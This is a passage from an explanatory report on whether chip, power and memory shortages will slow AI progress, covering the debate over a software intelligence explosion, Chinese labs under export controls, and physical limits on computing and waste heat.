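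Data centres take less time, but their owners still have to guess demand years ahead. In an example from Patel and Dean, companies that plan for AI investment to grow 30% a year, but then want 40%, would be about 20 gigawatts short by 2030. Workers could be scarce too. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed over 5,000 people, so building 100 gigawatts in the same way would take about 417,000. The United States has 8 million construction workers, and higher pay could attract many of them, but it has only 800,000 electricians.

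Buyers may also run short of cash. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track in June to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

### Rationing computing power

Until new supply arrives, AI companies have to ration computing power. In spring 2026, Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

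*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's latest chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, as when an agent works on a long job.

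Emberson and Sevilla then considered what would happen if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Together, these engineers would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. That is well within the chips' capacity for short requests, but could reach eight times their capacity for the longest ones.

They estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year at current prices, and supply 3.4-fold. Supply for agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 according to Epoch AI, but still much more slowly than demand. The demand figure is very uncertain because it comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Demand also can't outgrow supply for long without prices rising, and then many users would switch to smaller, cheaper models.

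This kind of shortage affects users before it affects research, because a company can close a video service and give the chips to its researchers. Usage limits may therefore tighten well before AI progress slows. The leading developers have also been buying a growing share of the world's computing power.

### How much the shortages could slow growth

Electricity projections give a rough idea of how fast AI computing power would grow if the bottlenecks persisted. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If chips also keep getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, the world's AI computing power would grow about 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4), compared with 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

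| | At 2.6-fold a year | At 1.75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over five years | 119-fold | 16-fold |
| Time to grow tenfold | 2.4 years | 4.1 years |
| Time to grow a hundredfold | 4.8 years | 8.2 years |

The slower rate may be too pessimistic, because the same calculation for 2025 gives growth of 2.1-fold (1.5 × 1.4), somewhat below what Epoch AI measured. But even at 1.75-fold a year, growth would still be fast, and the world would have 16 times as much AI computing power after five years.

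The effect on a timeline depends on how much more computing power the forecaster thinks AGI needs. The slower rate delays AGI by less than two years if it needs ten times as much as the world has now, and by nearly three and a half years if it needs a hundred times as much. The memory shortage is little reason to change a forecast of AGI in 2027, since most of the chips that will run that year already exist or are on order. A forecast for the mid-2030s depends much more on whether suppliers start building new factories now.

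## Whether better software can make up for limited hardware

Forecasts based on chip supply assume that AI can't get much better without more chips. That could stop being true once AI does AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, has already found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. That is a small gain, but if AI found such improvements faster and faster, it could get far past human level on existing chips, and a shortage of memory or power would barely slow takeoff.

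In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* counts algorithms, training data and improvements made after training as software. None of these requires a new factory, so the explosion could start before the growth in physical production that Binder calculated, and could be much faster.

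### How the loop could speed up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, a developer could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If the automated researchers make their own software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce can look for the next improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

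Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, reduces the balance between these forces to one number, usually written r. Davidson defines it as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. In the simplest model, where AI researchers are the only input and their number rises in step with software efficiency, each doubling of software takes

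2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If r is 1, all the later ones take four months too, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over three years. If r is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and all ten take 13 months. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and the tenth would finish after 341 years.

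So a forecaster needs to know r quite accurately, and nobody does. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues found that returns to research might be high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was mixed and varied by field. Davidson considers the returns "comfortably good enough" if computing power is no obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely.

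### The computing power that experiments need

The main reason to doubt that better software can make up for limited hardware is that AI research is experimental. Researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million more researchers, most of them would be waiting to use the same machines. They could design better experiments and waste fewer, but only up to a point, and then progress would slow as good ideas got harder to find. AI systems doing research also run on chips, so each one leaves slightly less computing power for experiments.

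Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, puts the objection in the form economists use:

Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Y is the speed of software progress, K the computing power available for experiments, and L the amount of research labour, human or AI. The weight a sets how much computing power counts relative to labour. The number p determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p).

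The sign of p matters most, because Y has a ceiling only if p is negative. In that case, L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches a limit that depends only on computing power. For example, with a = 0.5, p = −0.2 and K fixed at 1, increasing labour from 1 to 1,000 reduces L^p to 0.25 and the bracket to about 0.626. Raising that to the power −5 gives 10.4, so a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about ten times as fast.

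| p | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | 42,000 | none |

Epoch AI researchers had suggested a value of about −0.4 for p, based on a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were like manufacturing, no number of AI researchers could make software progress six times as fast as it is today. According to Davidson, other economic estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's.

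### Two opposite answers from the same data

Factories may be a poor guide to AI companies, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Their method relies on what companies do when prices change. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use computing in place of researchers will buy much more computing per researcher. One that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. In symbols,

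ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w their wage, r now the price of computing, and σ the elasticity. With σ = 2.58, for example, a doubling of wages relative to computing prices would lead companies to use six times as much computing per employee.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and the price of computing from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wages came from financial statements when available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

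Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, well above 1, which means that labour can readily replace computing power. Their second model, which replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In the formula above, multiplying labour by 1,000 speeds up progress about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

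The two models disagree because they use different prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Buyers behave this way when they can replace the expensive input with the cheap one. But the largest models grew faster than computing prices fell, so an experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments anyway, which suggests they had no good substitute.

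Taking account of the size of the largest models completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. This favours the second model, but its data are much weaker. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for research computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate comes entirely from changes in headcount. They warn that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

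According to Whitfill and Wu, an explosion is possible with an elasticity above 1 if returns to research are high enough. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and then human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts the formula but thinks p is closer to zero for AI research than for manufacturing, probably between −0.2 and 0. He gives seven reasons, which vary in strength.

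Several objections concern the economic estimates. These come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Estimates over longer periods also give a higher p, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around the more abundant input. Davidson thinks automated researchers working at machine speed could reorganise in days or weeks.

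These are good reasons to distrust a value of −0.4 taken from factories, but they give less support to any particular replacement. Davidson bases his own range mainly on where he thinks the ceiling is. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. But the dispute is about how much those measures would achieve, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

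His best argument is that researchers need experiments, and better software lets the same chips run more of them, so chips are not quite the right thing to hold fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles the output whatever p is, so the ceiling rises as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu's first model omits this effect, because better algorithms in that model multiply only the researchers.

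A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful. Better algorithms don't increase their number, because a developer will also use those algorithms to make the largest models more capable. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has been falling for a decade without slowing progress in algorithms. As of 2025, the number was nearly halving every year as the largest runs took up a growing share of the world's computing power.

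Past improvements in algorithms may have depended on growth in computing power, which would weaken the case that better software can make up for limited hardware. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured improvement came from a handful of innovations that help more in larger training runs. If so, developers got more out of the same few ideas by scaling up, and part of the apparent progress in software would stop if computing power stopped growing. Such innovations would also be hard to discover in small experiments. The past decade would then be weak evidence of how fast software would improve on a fixed stock of chips.

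Finally, Davidson argues that there may be several routes to much better AI, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Developers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. As with the research routes considered earlier, having several routes helps only if they don't all depend on the same scarce input, and generating data also takes a lot of computing power.

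Even within Davidson's range, a negative p would eventually limit progress if better software did not raise the ceiling, though the limit would come late. Values of −0.2 and 0 give similar speeds until AI labour is hundreds of times greater than the human contribution, but very different speeds once AI labour has grown 100,000-fold. Takeoff could therefore begin on existing chips but need new ones to finish.

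### How strong the loop is now

Some evidence from inside AI companies became available in 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic's progress as having roughly doubled in speed and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. That would mean AI assistance alone made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. According to Patel, the 10% of OpenAI researchers who used coding agents most increased their usage from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

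AI has clearly begun to speed up AI research, but a speed-up of 1.8 is consistent with every row of the table. It would be nearly all the acceleration a company could get on fixed hardware if p were −1, but only the start of a much larger one if p were 0.2. Anthropic was also adding hardware, with its spending on computing growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers could run more experiments as well as get more help from AI.

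In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that companies must invest exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and that better AI may be needed merely to stop progress from slowing.

To see what this means, it helps to have a number for the strength of the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes one that resembles the reproduction number of a disease:

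R = (share passed on × boost to research) / added difficulty

The boost is how much a small gain in AI ability raises research productivity. The share passed on is the part of the boost that remains after testing, training and release and reaches the next model. The added difficulty is how much harder further progress becomes after the same gain. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, and if R is below 1, the effect fades.

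If Naam's estimate measures the same thing, R is now between about 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an initial improvement of 1 leads to another of 0.2, then 0.04 and so on, totaling 1.25. The loop would add a quarter to progress from other sources, which is useful but far from an explosion.

METR's finding about Anthropic, which came out after Naam's estimate, doesn't refute him, because R also depends on how much harder the research became over the same period, and nobody has measured that separately. A company can progress quickly with R below 1 if it keeps adding people and chips. There may also be no visible jump when R passes 1, since the first self-amplifying gains would be small. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay, remained agnostic because it rests on so many assumptions.

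The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reached a similar conclusion less formally. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is improving itself and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he argues that friction builds up as companies add agents and computing power, so each addition helps less, and that these losses will prevent a fast takeoff.

### The time each cycle takes

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, and some predict infinite ability at a definite date, which nobody expects literally. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the models also go wrong well before ability becomes infinite, because they ignore the time it takes to get from one AI system to the next.

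Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) compares an intelligence explosion to the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps, although it seems smooth, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. The steps in AI are much longer. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving the main phase of training takes months, and replacing the current technology for printing chips would take decades.

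Ord proves that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if these cycles shrink towards zero quickly enough, however large each improvement is. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the ideal case in 1985. If AI ran the research that doubles computer speed, and the first doubling took two years, the faster machines would finish the second in one year, the third in six months, and infinitely many within four years. Real cycles have a minimum length because training and testing a model take time.

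A minimum cycle time still leaves room for a very fast takeoff. Suppose each cycle doubles software efficiency and takes half as long as the one before, starting at six months, but no cycle can be shorter than one month. The first three cycles take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and later ones take a month each. Ten cycles then make the software about a thousand times more efficient in 17.5 months, compared with about 12 months without the minimum.

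Ord expects progress to be exponential at first, at the speed of human research. He expects it to then accelerate while automation shortens the cycles, become exponential again at a much higher rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off as the software approaches its limits. He stresses that this is no reason for comfort, since merely running AI research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

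Ord's analysis also affects how to read the data. If an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, that would not be a sign of growth towards infinity, though many people would take it as one. A smooth curve with those growth rates never becomes infinite, but it would rise more than a thousandfold within a year. Ord suggests requiring developers to report how long their cycles take, which would give outsiders better evidence about a possible explosion than a few months of benchmark scores.

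### When software gets ahead of the hardware

Even after AI researchers work out how to build a superintelligent system, they might also lack the chips to run it. Burtsev models this with a quantity he calls physical headroom, the computing power available when the software reaches AGI divided by the computing power AGI needs. He assumes, purely for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the available computing power grows by about 28% a year.

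He tries three values for headroom in a scenario where software takes almost 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. With headroom of 8, hardware never delays progress. With headroom of 2, there is enough computing power for AGI but not for superintelligence, which on his assumptions arrives about four years late. With headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough even for AGI, which arrives about a year late, and superintelligence arrives nearly eight years late.

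Hardware matters more if software improves faster, because progress could then be held up by a shortage of chips. In Burtsev's quickest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. With headroom of 8, companies would still need 12.5 times more computing power. Building that would take ten years if computing power grew by 28% a year, or about two and a half years at the 2.6-fold annual growth measured in the year to mid-2026.

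The delay depends almost entirely on the assumed factor of 100. That factor is meant to include savings from better algorithms, but a software explosion would produce those savings, and if they were large enough, superintelligence might need no more chips than AGI. In Burtsev's model, software also keeps improving while the hardware catches up. But if research needs experiments on large models, a shortage of chips would slow software progress too.

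### What Chinese laboratories can do with fewer chips

American export controls are a rough test of whether better software can make up for limited hardware. They restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but those companies still have skilled researchers and access to published ideas. If hardware alone determined how capable models are, Chinese models should be far behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. In early December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon faces no export controls and is one of the largest designers of AI chips. Having plenty of hardware is evidently not enough to produce a leading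 model.

Effective compute at the frontier has grown about 10.7-fold a year, so three months of progress is only a 1.8-fold increase. A laboratory with equally good software and a tenth of the computing power should be about a year behind. If Moonshot has anywhere near that large a hardware disadvantage, it has made up most of the difference in some other way.

Better software is only one possible explanation for the three-month gap. A company can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from computing power that a competitor paid for. Chinese laboratories have also used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which gives them access to more hardware than they could import. And the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the true gap is longer than three months.

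Moonshot's expectations suggest that chips still matter a great deal. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company would expect the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas chips. It would not expect that if it could easily replace chips with clever research. The forecast is second-hand, though, and a company that wants looser controls has some reason to stress the harm they do.

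The Chinese case is stronger evidence about catching up than about a software explosion. A follower can copy proven methods and train its own models on a better model's answers. An AI company at the frontier has neither advantage, so it has to run the experiments that its followers can skip. However, Chinese laboratories have had a limited number of human researchers, while the case for an explosion depends on having millions of automated ones.

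### The odds

In 2025, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, after allowing for computing bottlenecks. He defined it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. At the recent rate of progress, an increase that large would take nearly five years.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave similar odds on Patel's podcast. He saw a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would improve its software by many orders of magnitude with a roughly fixed supply of chips and human-made data. That would fit about ten years of progress into six months. He called this his main disagreement with Kokotajlo, whose odds are above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly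 afterwards.

The gap between Erdil's and Davidson's views may be even smaller than the gap between their estimates. Erdil's estimate has a deadline, so it includes the chance that AI won't be able to do the research by 2029. If he put the chance of automation by then at 50%, his probability of an explosion following it would be 20–40%. Erdil, who is sceptical about software, and Davidson, who wrote the best-known reply to the sceptics, would then roughly agree that an explosion is less likely than not but that the chance is far from negligible.

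*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven economists, examines the same possibilities and lists several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, of computing power for training or running models, and of experiments. In a summary of the paper, METR (2026) says that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of these, and that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up progress in algorithms.

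Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For instance, an AI company could give some research teams 100 times as many AI agents without changing their computing power for experiments. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula predicts that these teams would work about twice as fast if p is −1, six times as fast if it is −0.2, and 17 times as fast if it is 0.2.

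## How far away the limits set by physics are

Landauer's limit, the best-known physical limit on computing, would allow chips to become about three million times more energy-efficient than they are now. Chips of the present type would probably stop improving much sooner, at roughly 200 times their 2023 efficiency. Waste heat also limits how much energy people can use on Earth. These limits rule out endless exponential growth, but AI could change enormously before reaching them, and they can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

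### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Ordinary computers erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. If the output is 0, nobody can tell from it which of three possible pairs of inputs went in. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that losing information this way has an unavoidable cost. Thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so when two possible states of a chip become one, the chip has to give off heat to its surroundings. The minimum for each bit is

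E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Comparing this with real chips requires an estimate of how many bits each arithmetic operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about ten for 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The ceiling is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10¹³ at their peak, which leaves room for a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude. For real workloads, Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹², after allowing for cooling, idle time and data movement.

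Estimating when processors will reach a physical limit requires a growth rate. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that they would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, because their efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. But since 2000 it has doubled only about every 2.7 years, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. A three-millionfold gain takes 21.5 doublings, which is 34 years at the older rate and 58 at the newer one.

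Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than the limit.

### Why conventional chips would stop earlier

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become if engineers kept the present basic design. In their model, each arithmetic operation uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

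E = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors switched, each with one wire, and Q is the energy per switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

Each of these has a practical minimum. Random heat could flip a switch that used only Landauer's minimum, so Ho and colleagues set Q at roughly 10 to 350 times that amount. They estimated that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. Capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, even as transistors shrank. Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy, but at the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off. Ho and colleagues considered 0.1 volts the lowest realistic value.

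At the middle value of each range, the switches and the short wires inside the arithmetic unit each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. These figures exclude fetching data from memory, which takes far more energy, as Dettmers emphasizes, so a working chip would probably fall short of the calculated ceiling.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the ceiling on energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so they expected efficiency to improve about 207-fold before it stopped. Their estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the improvement could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The B200, released in 2024, is already 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. The ceiling is still more than four orders of magnitude below the efficiency that Landauer's limit would allow.

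If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips will reach this limit around 2044. If it grows 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI and EPRI use for AI hardware, they will reach it around 2039. Many AI timelines run past those dates, so this limit, unlike Landauer's, could matter to them. But it applies only to the conventional design. Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing, optical connections and computing inside memory, which researchers are pursuing because they would avoid some of this energy use.

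The ceiling also sets a minimum price for computation. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, so electricity is now a small part of the total cost. If chips became free, electricity would be the whole cost. At the ceiling, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would power about 10²² 16-bit operations. The electricity for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI projects for 2030, would cost about $10 million. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would cost about $3 trillion. Her long-horizon anchor of 10³⁷ would cost nearly $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, unless better algorithms reduced the requirement. The limit could therefore make some brute-force routes to AGI unaffordable, but a forecaster would have to know how much computation AGI needs to tell which ones.

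### Is the brain already near its limits?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. If so, hardware could improve a great deal after it matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might bring those improvements very quickly. Jacob Cannell argued instead, in the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*, that the brain is already close to the practical limits, so machines that matched it would have little room left for a sudden takeoff.

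A bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would be wrong half the time, so he assumes that a reliable one needs roughly 6 to 60 times as much. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass the bit on. The result is about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, close to what the wires in real chips use. All the wiring in a brain would then need between 0.1 and 1 watt, and he estimates that the computation in the synapses needs about as much again. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it would be within a factor of ten or so of the minimum.

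The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer could also use reliable bits without losing much energy, because it could in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit when erasing it. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which don't recover that energy, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

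*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a prize contest for technical criticism in which Cannell's model of wires did badly. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that the voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length at practically the same time, so there are no tiles copying a bit from one to the next. Another user, spxtr, tested the claimed minimum on a real cable. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. It therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the lowest value Cannell's model allows. The contest's organizer, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

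The cable shows that Cannell's figure isn't a law of physics, but not that chips can do much better. A cable like that is far too thick to fit on a chip, and spxtr attributed the high energy use of chip wires to engineering constraints. Cannell's narrower claim, that GPUs had one or two orders of magnitude left before their practical limits, has held up better. Ho and colleagues, including Ege Erdil, who had won a prize for criticizing Cannell, later estimated 2.3 orders of magnitude.

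Even so, the narrower claim is a weak reason to expect a slow takeoff. A data centre isn't limited, as a brain is, by the energy a body can supply and the heat it can remove. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an AI worker could use 250 kilowatts, more than 10,000 times as much power as a brain, for $25 an hour. One commenter similarly argued that people can just make more GPUs. Cannell replied that this takes time, because Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year. That is a good argument against a takeoff within days, but it concerns factory output rather than physics. Cannell expected smooth but "crazy transformative" progress, leading to a singularity around 2048.

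### Forethought's estimates of the room left

Forethought has tried to estimate how much further effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, in what it calls a rough research note.

| Source of progress | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (9–15) | 5 to learn as efficiently as a person, then 4–10 more |
| Chip technology | about 2 with conventional chips, 6 in all | the ceiling from Ho and colleagues, then Landauer's limit |
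| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times as much energy |
| Chip production in space | 9 more | all of the sun's output |

Excluding space, the total is 23 orders of magnitude. At its recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would take about 22 years to grow that much. If Forethought's estimate is ten orders of magnitude too high, growth could still continue at this rate for more than 12 years.

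The software estimate is the largest and the weakest. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP of brain activity, so the AI would be five orders of magnitude less efficient. The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in the estimate come from judgements about how far AI could surpass human learning. For example, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and brains had to evolve to fit inside a body.

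None of this follows from a law of physics, and no equivalent of Landauer's limit is known for learning. The software estimate also depends heavily on the starting point. On present trends, the largest training runs of 2026 would use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If a run of that size were enough to match top experts, the first gap would shrink from 5 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the whole software estimate to about 10. The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime is uncertain by about two orders of magnitude either way, because it depends on the brain's computing power.

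The estimate for chip technology has the firmest basis, but about four of its six orders of magnitude depend on a kind of chip that nobody knows how to make. Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on the energy available to run the chips. It estimates that AI uses 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this could rise to 10–30%. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as people use now, which looks too high. Binder calculated that panels covering all the world's land would supply about 330 times current use. Using his figure reduces the room for growth in chip production by one order of magnitude.

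The distance to physical limits affects how long progress could keep accelerating, but an intelligence explosion could also stop before reaching them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down because further improvements become too hard to find. Most of the physically possible improvement would then remain unrealized.

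### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how soon growing energy use would make this a problem. People use 633 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The Earth intercepts about 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight and absorbs 70% of it, or 3.83 million. That is about 6,050 times human energy use. If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, human heat will equal absorbed sunlight after

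t = ln(6,050) / r = 8.7 / r

years. That is 58 years at 15% growth and 290 years at 3%.

Nachtrieb and Smith themselves use a higher threshold, the boiling point of water, which the Earth's surface would reach after 67 years of 15% growth. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that people could not survive nearly that long. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so warming the Earth by 3°C takes only about 4% more heat than it absorbs now. Human energy use would supply that extra heat after about 37 years of 15% growth, or about 185 years of 3% growth.

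The arithmetic is right, but the 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centres, and the calculation applies it to all the energy people use. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which Sharma puts at 0.24% of the world's energy, and AI accounted for only part of that. If data centres grow at 15% and everything else at 2%, the heat from human energy use takes about 98 years to equal absorbed sunlight. For the first 46 years, data centres would use less energy than everything else combined. Nachtrieb and Smith use separate rates of 15% and 2% in their simulation, but not in the calculation that gives 67 years.

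Total energy use could grow by 15% a year or more in an industrial explosion like Binder's. A 6,050-fold increase is 12.6 doublings, which would take about 25 years if energy use doubled every two years. But that kind of growth starts only after AGI. Solar power would also add much less heat than fossil fuels or nuclear power, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight the panels use anyway.

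Growth on this scale could continue in space, and Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power there the obvious next step. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. Nachtrieb and Smith also list several things that might slow AI long before heat does, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of human-written text for training.

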